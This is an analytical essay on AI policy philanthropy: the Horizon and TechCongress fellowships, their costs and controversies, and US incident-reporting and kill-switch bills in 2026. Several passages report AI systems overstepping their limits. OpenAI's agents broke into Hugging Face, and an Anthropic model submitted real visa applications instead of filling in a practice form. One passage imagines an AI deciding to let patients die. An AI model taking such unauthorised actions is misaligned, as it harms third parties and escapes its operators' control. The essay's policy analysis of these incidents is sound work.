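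Toner's best guess was that AI would keep improving unevenly, with surprising weaknesses alongside its strengths, which would give governments time to experiment and adapt. If AI instead made ten years of progress in six months, she said, a government would not have time to form a commission, write a report and debate it in the next legislative session. A centre like CSET does most of its work at that slower pace, so in the faster case its value would lie mainly in the people it had already trained and the officials who already trusted them.

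## Paying for experts to work in government

The Horizon fellowship, which places technical experts in government offices and think tanks, grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit CSET's first staff in 2019 and met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was "really risky", he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He knew of few programmes that could train the technical people, so he ran one for Open Philanthropy as a trial. In 2022 it became a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with Zwetsloot as director.

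This kind of placement wasn't new. TechCongress, a nonprofit, has put technologists in congressional offices since 2015, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has an older programme for scientists.

### From application to office

Open Philanthropy set out the application steps for its first class in 2021, and most programmes follow roughly the same ones. Applicants don't need policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, lists written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. TechCongress removes names from applications before the first review.

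The programmes then train their fellows. Open Philanthropy's first fellows studied remotely for about seven hours a week over eight weeks and spent a weekend in Washington, so they could keep their jobs during the training. They practised writing for officials and learned which offices do what. TechCongress brings its fellows to Washington for three weeks of full-time orientation, where they study floor procedure, committee work and oversight letters, then visit universities, companies and campaign groups.

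Fellows then look for a host. The programme introduces them to offices and coaches them for interviews, but the office decides whether to take them. Open Philanthropy gave its first think tank and agency fellows two months to find a place or leave the programme. Horizon reports that it matches nearly 100% of its fellows, and according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* nobody in its programme has ever failed to find a placement. Even before ChatGPT, TechCongress fellows received an average of seven offers each in 2020, and 100 offices wanted the 30 congressional fellows AAAS had in 2019. These figures show strong demand, though for skilled staff whom somebody else would pay.

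The programme or its partner usually pays the fellow, and the host supervises the work. The legal basis depends on the host. Federal law generally forbids outsiders to pay officials for their government work, so a fellow in an agency needs an exception. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits, normally for up to two years, with the two sides agreeing on who pays. In Congress, fellows work under House and Senate rules. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association that sponsors congressional fellows, explains in its *General Information* that its fellows are employees of neither the association nor Congress and receive a stipend instead of a salary.

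TechCongress fellows must follow the House code of conduct, the limits on gifts and on payment for speeches and articles, and the ban on soliciting gifts. They also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, which TechCongress defines by the financial interests of the fellow and of people close to the fellow, such as a partner or dependents. This definition would cover a fellow who owned Nvidia shares, but not one paid by a foundation that wanted Congress to pass a particular AI policy, which is the situation critics later objected to.

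Fellows in Congress research issues, brief members, prepare hearings and help draft bills. Those in agencies write policy documents, coordinate with other departments and brief senior officials. The work can have little to do with AI. One of Horizon's first fellows helped run the health department's programme of free home tests and masks for COVID, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

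Most of the first class of government fellows worked outside government. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy announced in 2022, ten went to think tanks (including one to CSET), three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Ten of the 15 worked on AI and the other five on biosecurity.

### What a fellow costs

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre think tank, uses a cheaper model. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. FAI therefore doesn't have to replace their salaries or find offices for them. However, this model can't bring in engineers from outside government.

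| Programme | Size | Yearly pay | Cost per fellow | After the fellowship, by the programme's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022 | 15 | Varied with experience | About $191,000, including training and other costs | Became Horizon's first cohort |
| Horizon, 2026 cohort | Part of a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni | $113,000; juniors $75,000 | About $131,000 in pay and stipends | 100% in policy, public service or graduate study |
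| Horizon, 2027 cohort | Begins in 2027 | $130,000; juniors $78,000; seniors $190,000 or more | Up to $153,000 in pay and stipends | Over 90% in full-time policy or government roles |
| TechCongress, 2026 and 2027 | 15 placed in 2026; nearly 140 since 2015 | For 2027: $100,600 mid-career; $78,000 early-career | Up to $114,000 in pay and benefits | About a third each in government, think tanks or civil society, and industry |
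| FAI conservative fellowship | Groups of congressional and administration staff | Fellows already have jobs | Training only | In government when they join |

The costs in the table don't all measure the same thing. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records $2,869,940 for the whole programme, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. The Horizon and TechCongress figures cover one mid-level fellow's pay and benefits for a full year (mid-career level at TechCongress), and leave out recruitment, training and programme staff. On this basis, Horizon's 2027 fellows cost about a third more than TechCongress's, mostly because their salaries are higher.

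Total spending doesn't give a better figure, because it also covers workshops, career advice and grants to other organisations. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows Horizon's yearly expenses rising from $0.2 million to $4.2 million and then $5.2 million. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. One programme has therefore helped to pay for another, so they are less separate than they look.

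TechCongress has found it harder to grow than the number of willing offices would suggest. It had placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to place 20 the next year (TechCongress 2025), but it placed 15 (Khan, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). The limit may have been a shortage of money or good applicants, but probably wasn't a lack of demand from Congress.

### Why urgency favours placement

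Open Philanthropy closed applications for its first class of fellows on 15 September 2021 and expected the congressional fellows to start in February 2022 and the others in spring or summer. Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed at the end of August 2026, and most of those fellows will start the next summer. A funder can therefore place fellows in government within five to twelve months of the application deadline. By comparison, CSET took 31 months to grow past 50 staff.

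In 2026 Horizon shortened this further. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a fellowship for people who can work on AI security in federal agencies "from day one", with applications due on 22 July and placements as soon as possible. Horizon wanted experienced people, if possible with a security clearance, and skipped the months of training. The notice appeared on 3 July, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack wasn't the reason. Horizon gave more general reasons, citing the newest models and a shortage of expert staff that was slowing the government's response. The fellowship is a direct example of urgency speeding up placement.

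The faster programme also costs more. Fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000, which is above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellowship shouldn't pay so much that it attracts people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. Higher pay may be right for a year of urgent work, but it makes fellows less likely to stay in government when the funding ends.

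Placing experts in government also has limits, even when it happens quickly. Fellows work on what their host wants, and a junior adviser in a senator's office can explain a testing regime but can't create one. TechCongress tells applicants that it is "honestly rare" to pass a bill during a fellowship. Busy fellows also have little time to work out how a regulator would test a model or what a licence should require. Government posts can disappear too, as many did when federal agencies lost staff in 2025.

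### Do fellows stay, and does it matter?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service reports very high retention. In its call for the 2026 cohort, it said that 100% of alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service jobs or to graduate programmes. In its call a year later, it put the share in full-time policy and government roles at "over 90%". Some alumni may have left the field in between, or Horizon may have stopped counting graduate students. Both figures come from Horizon itself, which has a reason to report high retention because it needs applicants and donors.

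TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government. Horizon's figure is much higher, but it counts all policy work, including at think tanks. Counted the same way, TechCongress's share would be at least two-thirds, and nearly 100% if policy jobs in industry were included. The share who stay in government is more useful to a funder that wants expertise inside the state, and Horizon's headline figure doesn't show it.

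Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* is the closest thing to an outside evaluation of Horizon. The charity evaluator interviewed several fellows and other people in US policy before recommending Horizon. All the fellows it interviewed felt that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is some evidence that the programme influenced their choice, but they had good reason to be grateful to it, which may have biased their answers. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers with any confidence.

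No published study compares fellows with similar people who didn't get a fellowship. Without that comparison, even an accurate figure of 90% is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because the programmes choose people who already want these careers. Horizon looks for applicants willing to live on public salaries, and such people might well have found policy jobs anyway.

Suppose that 90% of a class of 15 go into policy work, and that 60% would have done so without the fellowship. The 60% is a guess for the sake of the example. The fellowship then added

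15 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 4.5 people

to the field. At the 2022 cost of $2.87 million, each addition cost about $638,000, against $213,000 if the fellowship gets the credit for everyone who stayed. If 80% would have gone into policy anyway, the cost rises to $1.9 million. These sums ignore the value of the work fellows do during the year itself, which may be the larger benefit if a policy window happens to be open.

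Horizon could measure the difference fairly cheaply by asking the finalists it narrowly turned down where they work now. The chosen candidates were presumably a little stronger, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be much better than none.

Retention also affects the earlier comparison of placement with slow research. Assuming an early window leads to a late one half the time, research scored 1.8 and placement scored 1.4 if everyone stayed. Placement scores 1.0 if only a third of the fellows remain by year 5, and 1.34 if 90% remain, which is Horizon's own figure. Placement therefore trails research even at Horizon's rate, though it would lead at that rate if there were only one window.

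How long fellows stay in policy doesn't measure their influence. Someone can spend twenty years in policy without changing a decision, and a fellow who returns to industry after a year may have stopped a bad clause from becoming law. Better evidence would be what supervisors did differently because of a fellow's advice, or whether an office later created a permanent technical post. There are scattered cases of this kind, such as the Senate Commerce Committee hiring its Horizon fellow full-time.

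### The 2023 controversy

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's main partners on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license developers of advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

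Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Another objection concerned conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows.

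Horizon and its funder rejected most of this. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen for beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine denied that money was a motive and argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller ones. He added that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while the programme was its own. Moskovitz pledged to give any return on his Anthropic investment to charity.

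The record supports some of the denials better than others. The launch post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, described the aim as a larger community working where US policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Politico also found a 2022 document that invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Formally, a fellow also needed Open Philanthropy's agreement to renew for a second term. The programme therefore began with a preference for people who shared its funder's concerns, and Horizon later dropped that wording. But the fellows were not uniform. One of the first went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government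 technology, a subject much like those Raji wanted Congress to hear more about.

Politico did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit the funder. Blumenthal's spokesman wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Heinrich's office replied that its fellow worked under senior staff. The arrangement looked bad regardless of what fellows contributed to the policies of 2023. The public could learn a fellow's sponsor from Horizon's website, but had to trace the money one step further to find Open Philanthropy.

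Horizon's funding has since become harder to trace. Granted AI records $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, more than Horizon's combined expenses for two of the years in its filings. Grantable's list of 2024 gifts includes $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which donors give money to a sponsoring charity and then recommend where it should go. The filings name the sponsor but not the donor, so these gifts could have come from new or existing supporters. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, but readers have to take that on trust. TechCongress has a simpler safeguard, a rule that no single funder may provide more than 20% of its budget.

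Conservatives later made a similar complaint about a different policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls on AI chips. Many effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) support these controls. One Horizon fellow had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow was involved.

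The timing is suggestive at most. Many national security conservatives already wanted these controls, and Banks may have picked a fellow who agreed with him. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which doesn't suggest a partisan operation. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

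Horizon has also worked directly with conservatives. Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises a workshop that Horizon ran with FAI in Washington in August 2026, and past participants have gone on to both organisations' fellowships. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists the previous year's attendees at the White House science office, the federal centre that tests AI models and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The partnership should make placements easier under a Republican administration, and it gives FAI some influence over who enters the field.

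### Should Congress hire its own experts?

Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks private technology fellowships do good, especially if skilled people stay in government. But he sees the fellowships as a sign that Congress isn't doing its job. He asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

Congress used to pay for experts of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised committees on science and technology for 23 years. Committee heads asked for the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the results. OTA gave some quick advice and wrote long analyses that could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It produced some 750 reports, or about 33 a year. In the mid-1990s Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished it as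 part of a drive for smaller government.

OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of FAI, who proposed a new version with Kosar in 2018, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is small beside the federal budget and about twice what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025 ($48.5 million). That sum would also pay for about 650 Horizon fellows at the 2027 middle rate, far more than the programmes have ever placed.

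A permanent office has advantages that 650 fellows wouldn't. Its staff answer to Congress rather than a donor, so Stretton's and Skaggs's objections mostly don't apply. Both parties can use the same report. Staff can also build on the office's earlier work, whereas each new fellow starts again. A permanent office can also work quickly. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

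In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that now does part of OTA's old job. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, though Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but no replacement for OTA. It grew in the same years as the fellowships, which is mild evidence against the worry that free fellows remove Congress's reason to hire. But nobody knows how large the team would be without the fellowships.

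Kosar attributes the gap to politics. Congress can fund its support offices at any level, but voters tend to think it already has too many staff, so few members will argue for more. OTA's closure also complicates his case, because a hostile majority can close even a permanent office in one budget.

Zwetsloot agrees with much of this. He told Politico that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs the capacity "in-house, permanently". The disagreement is about what a donor should do in the meantime. A foundation can pay for a fellow this year, but it can't appropriate money for Congress, and it would owe tax on any grant it earmarked for lobbying to revive OTA. It can also pay for research on how a new office should work, whom it should hire and how it could survive a change of majority. That work is slow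 and less visible than a cohort of fellows, and its success depends on members of Congress who haven't yet wanted the office.

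## Writing policy proposals before a crisis

A fellow in a senator's office can explain a policy and look for allies, but somebody has to write the policy first. Funders who expect a short window therefore have good reason to pay for proposals that officials could adopt at once. Drafting costs little compared with founding a think tank, and the tax rules for charities allow most of it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a test of this approach, because several AI policy texts were ready when it happened.

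### What an official needs

Few people in AI policy would object to the idea that AI companies should tell the government when something goes badly wrong, but an official who wanted to act on it the morning after an accident would still have to decide which companies must report, to which office, and what counts as going wrong. A proposal that is ready to use names an agency, gives it legal authority and contains the wording of the rule. It sets the thresholds of size or ability at which the rule applies to a company or model. It also has a budget, a sponsor in the legislature and someone whom officials already trust to explain it.

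Drafting a proposal can reveal problems that general research misses. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that has since closed, wrote model legislation for a federal AI safety office and was often asked which department should run it. Its staff studied the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and learned that Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the obvious choice for technical work on AI, doesn't regulate companies and didn't want to. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

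A rule also depends on its legal authority. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the companies didn't object to the basic idea, and the work amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months. But the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, and some conservatives thought this misused the law. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

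Thresholds go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define and update the threshold, though they admit that agencies are less directly accountable to voters than legislators are.

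### Incident reporting, from a sentence to a bill

In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that settles many of these questions for incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose serious risks. Those developers would then have to report an incident within seven days of learning about it, or sooner if the danger was imminent.

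The bill's list of incidents includes the theft of model weights and a model trying to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. It also includes some discoveries about what a model can do, such as give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or greatly speed up AI research without prompting. Companies would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, such as a safeguard failure that did no damage because the user didn't want to cause any.

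A company has a reason to keep such a report vague. As Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a candid account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. Moran's bill would stop courts from using a report against the company that filed it, though they could still hear the same facts from other sources. It would also stop governments from using the information to regulate the company, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting rule. These limits should encourage honest reports, but they would make it harder for a regulator to act on a pattern of small failures at one company, a tradeoff the original sentence doesn't mention.

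Moran's bill is already written. It names an agency and includes a way to set thresholds, subpoena powers and fines of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, but it has no budget and doesn't establish who would read the reports. LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists Moran as the only sponsor and shows no progress since the bill's referral to a committee on 25 June. The bill would also have taken months to have any effect. If Congress had passed it on 25 June, the secretary could have waited until 22 December to name the companies it covered.

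Congress had considered the subject before. Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) records that the House science committee approved a bill of that name by voice vote in September 2024, five days after its introduction, and lists no later action. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a milder bill that the committee had in 2026, which would have NIST run a voluntary programme and keep a national database of AI flaws.

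### Nunn-Lugar

The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Open Philanthropy used to introduce its AI governance work, is the most encouraging case of prepared work being ready when a crisis came. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 tonnes of other material that could be used in bombs, and more than a million people working in its nuclear facilities. Ash Carter, a Harvard physicist, and his colleagues warned that losing even 0.01% of the weapons, about three, could cause destruction not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, calculated that the Soviet government could keep control of 99% of its weapons and still lose 250.

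The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded the task force that produced Carter's report. Shortly before the report was published in November 1991, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for Carter and his colleagues to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Three Senate staff members, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs, were already working on a similar plan, and Carter stayed after the meeting to draft the legislation with them.

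Earlier that month Nunn had dropped a broader plan to give the Soviet Union $1 billion in aid from the defence budget, because too many legislators opposed it. The new bill let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help destroy and guard Soviet weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, and President Bush signed it that December. Congress later revised the programme several times and extended it to other kinds of weapons and more countries. By 2013 it had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads and eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites.

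The foundations' proposal met most of the tests for a shelf-ready policy: it had an agency with money, sponsors from both parties and an expert whom the senators found convincing. But the text of the law wasn't ready. Four people could write it quickly because they had already done the analysis, so the foundations' main contributions were the research and the introduction to the senators. Nunn-Lugar may therefore be better evidence for funding analysis and introductions to legislators than for funding finished bills.

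The case is weaker evidence that the foundations' money changed the outcome, because the senators' staff might have written a similar law without Carter. Open Philanthropy also chose the story as an inspiring example. It cautioned that AI risks differ from those of loose warheads, and said it wasn't using the story to argue that aggressive arms control for AI is an urgent priority. Nearly everyone in the Senate agreed that stolen warheads would be a disaster, but people who worry about AI still disagree about whether particular rules would make it safer.

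Policymakers have also used existing proposals in other crises. In 2008 the US Treasury used a three-page draft from months earlier as the starting point for its rescue of the banks. gabsherm also describes the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. Congress drew on them for a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The law is the closest precedent for AI incident reporting, but Congress took more than a year after the hack to pass it, even with the recommendations already written.

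### When the prepared plan is a bad one

The war in Iraq also began with a prepared agenda. In 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein. Its signatories included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who became the two most senior civilians at the Pentagon in 2001. Later in 1998, Congress passed a law making a change of government in Iraq official US policy.

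These ideas didn't determine foreign policy when George W. Bush took office. He had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, was cautious about acting without allies. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave supporters of these ideas more influence within the administration. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but fear of terrorists with chemical or biological weapons made the old case for removing Hussein more persuasive. The administration built public support for war. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stocks of such weapons. Its decision to disband the Iraqi army contributed to years of violence.

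As a shelf-ready proposal, this one did very well. Its supporters had a law that backed it, held the right jobs and could explain their plan to a president who was looking for one. The crisis gave power to the best-placed people, even though their plan had little to do with the event. The State Department had also prepared detailed work on how to govern Iraq after the war, and the Pentagon largely ignored it.

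An AI crisis could go wrong in the same way. A reader of the "February 2020 checklist" essay imagined criminals causing a recession with an openly available model that is very good at hacking. Politicians might then ban open models and treat the whole matter as a security problem, giving less attention to the risk that companies lose control of their own systems. Anyone who had already drafted a ban would have an advantage, even if a ban were the wrong response.

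Funders can reduce this risk by asking how an unfriendly government might use the powers they propose. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because the US government seemed to them to be abusing authorities meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the AI company Anthropic over a contract dispute. They acknowledged that a government might need wider powers in a real emergency. Their proposals focus on information, staff and testing, which are harder to abuse but do less to stop a dangerous model.

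### The argument over warning shots

Advocates of preparing proposals in advance often assume that a warning shot will come and that people will recognise it. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks both assumptions are dangerous. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster that campaigners are trying to prevent. She also argues that a disaster serves as a warning only to people who already understand what it means.

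Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. Hospitals report the deaths separately. One blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and others have started a debate about end-of-life care. Elmore therefore wants campaigners to teach the public about AI risk now, and she would want this even if no shock ever came. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she already had firm views about what it would mean if a computer could talk like that.

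Leicht reached a similar conclusion about the people who work on policy. He also doubts that anyone would recognise AI as the cause of a pandemic, because a pathogen spreads much faster than information about its origin. He compares a bad response to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He thinks policy groups could prepare better by investing in ways to trace harm back to AI quickly and by allying with trade unions and AI ethicists. If no shock comes, the current policy window may be the best these groups get.

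Some of Elmore's readers agreed about the groundwork but defended planning for sudden changes. One suggested speaking of windows of opportunity instead, so that nobody has to hope for deaths. Another thought accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them, as investigators do after air crashes, and less because they create political will. This supports incident reporting, since engineers can't study accidents that companies don't disclose.

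The checklist essay, written for an event in early 2026, recommends that every AI organisation plan for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, with specific tasks that staff update twice a year. It also recommends working backwards from each crisis to ask what staff would wish they had already done. The author later added that people had found such plans very helpful during the smaller response to the Hugging Face break-in. This is weak evidence because it comes from unnamed readers who chose to write in, but hardly anyone else has reported trying the method.

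The disagreement is partly about whether the shock has to convince legislators or voters. Members of Congress reacted the same week OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, but AI didn't become most voters' top concern. Elmore's kind of public education may therefore matter more for passing a bill against opposition than for getting one introduced.

### What was on the shelf

People who wanted better preparation disagreed about what was missing. gabsherm thought the proposals existed but advocates lacked the relationships to use them. CAIP thought many proposals were unfinished, and listed eleven ideas that needed more drafting, although a useful bill can be three pages long. For example, the research group GovAI suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of the world. It had worked out the profit brackets but not the clause that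 a company could put in its charter. CAIP's model of a good white paper was the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for an AI early warning system, which specified a budget, staff numbers and where in government the system would sit.

*Radical Optionality*, from April 2026, is closer to a plan than to a set of bills. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Like the funders, they think this ability takes years to build. They want reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. A whistleblower bill was already in Congress, but most of the other measures would still have to be written into law.

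California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws that define a "critical safety incident" in identical words. Within days of OpenAI's admission, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI examined these laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four types of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in had to meet all of the fourth type's conditions to qualify under it, and it was uncertain whether it met any. The lawyers concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

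Ready-made bills are easy to copy, but legislators copy their weaknesses too. If a bill spreads from one state to two others before anyone has tested it on a real accident, all three can end up with the same gap. Arnold and Llerena recommended reports on anything that would change the public's understanding of the risk, even if it caused no harm. They also recommended letting an agency revise the list of reportable events and demand details, because OpenAI's summary left out how hard it was for the agents to escape. But they gave this advice after the accident, when some of the federal bills were already finished.

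### July to December 2026

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had done it. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which his staff had almost certainly written earlier. The bill would set up a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also create an AI Risk Board inside NIST within 90 days (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). CAIP's talks with NIST staff suggest that NIST could be a poor place for the board if the board ever had to enforce anything.

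Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, but the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* traced it to a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, released seven weeks earlier. The sponsors kept the parts on transparency, audits and incidents, dropped those on the workforce and research, and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a text prepared in advance becoming a bill once the issue drew attention.

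| Text | Who would report | What it would have meant for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of the most advanced models | Arguably no duty to report |
| H.R. 9333, June | Volunteers, to NIST | No duty to report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June | Developers that the Commerce Department names | Probably a report within seven days, with subpoenas available to get more |
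| FRONTIER Act, July | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A report within 72 hours, in Canary's reading, but no power to investigate |
| Federal guidance, October | Volunteers, to three agencies | A "control incident" that the agencies would like to hear about |

Neither mandatory federal bill was complete. Moran's bill included investigative powers but no funding, and it had no second sponsor. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors and proposed a new under secretary at Commerce, but it included no funding or subpoena power and dropped the discussion draft's whistleblower protections. Combining the best parts of the two would have taken a few days of drafting, the sort of work a small grant can fund.

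On 23 July Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against a dangerous system. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would give that power to Commerce and deny it to the rest of the federal government, including the president. The Kill Switch Act generally covers models that used at least $100 million in computing, according to the office's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. Winter and Bullock had used that figure three months earlier as their example of a number that goes out of date.

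Trahan said in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that the break-in could be the first in a series of escalating accidents. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation and stronger federal oversight. But in mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor, and in early December AP still expected legislation to face an uphill battle. For incident reporting at least, gabsherm seems closer to the truth than CAIP, because Congress had enough legislative text but lacked floor time, agreement on which department should be in charge, and a president who wanted a law.

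The executive branch acted faster because it didn't need a vote. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was meant to fill in a practice form, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. As Hoefer recounts, a new White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Days later NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly issued voluntary practices for handling such cases. These define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. The practices also cover near misses, as GovAI had recommended. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI for years, but Hoefer doesn't show that the agencies took the idea from GovAI, and it could have come from aviation,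 which has collected reports of near misses for decades.

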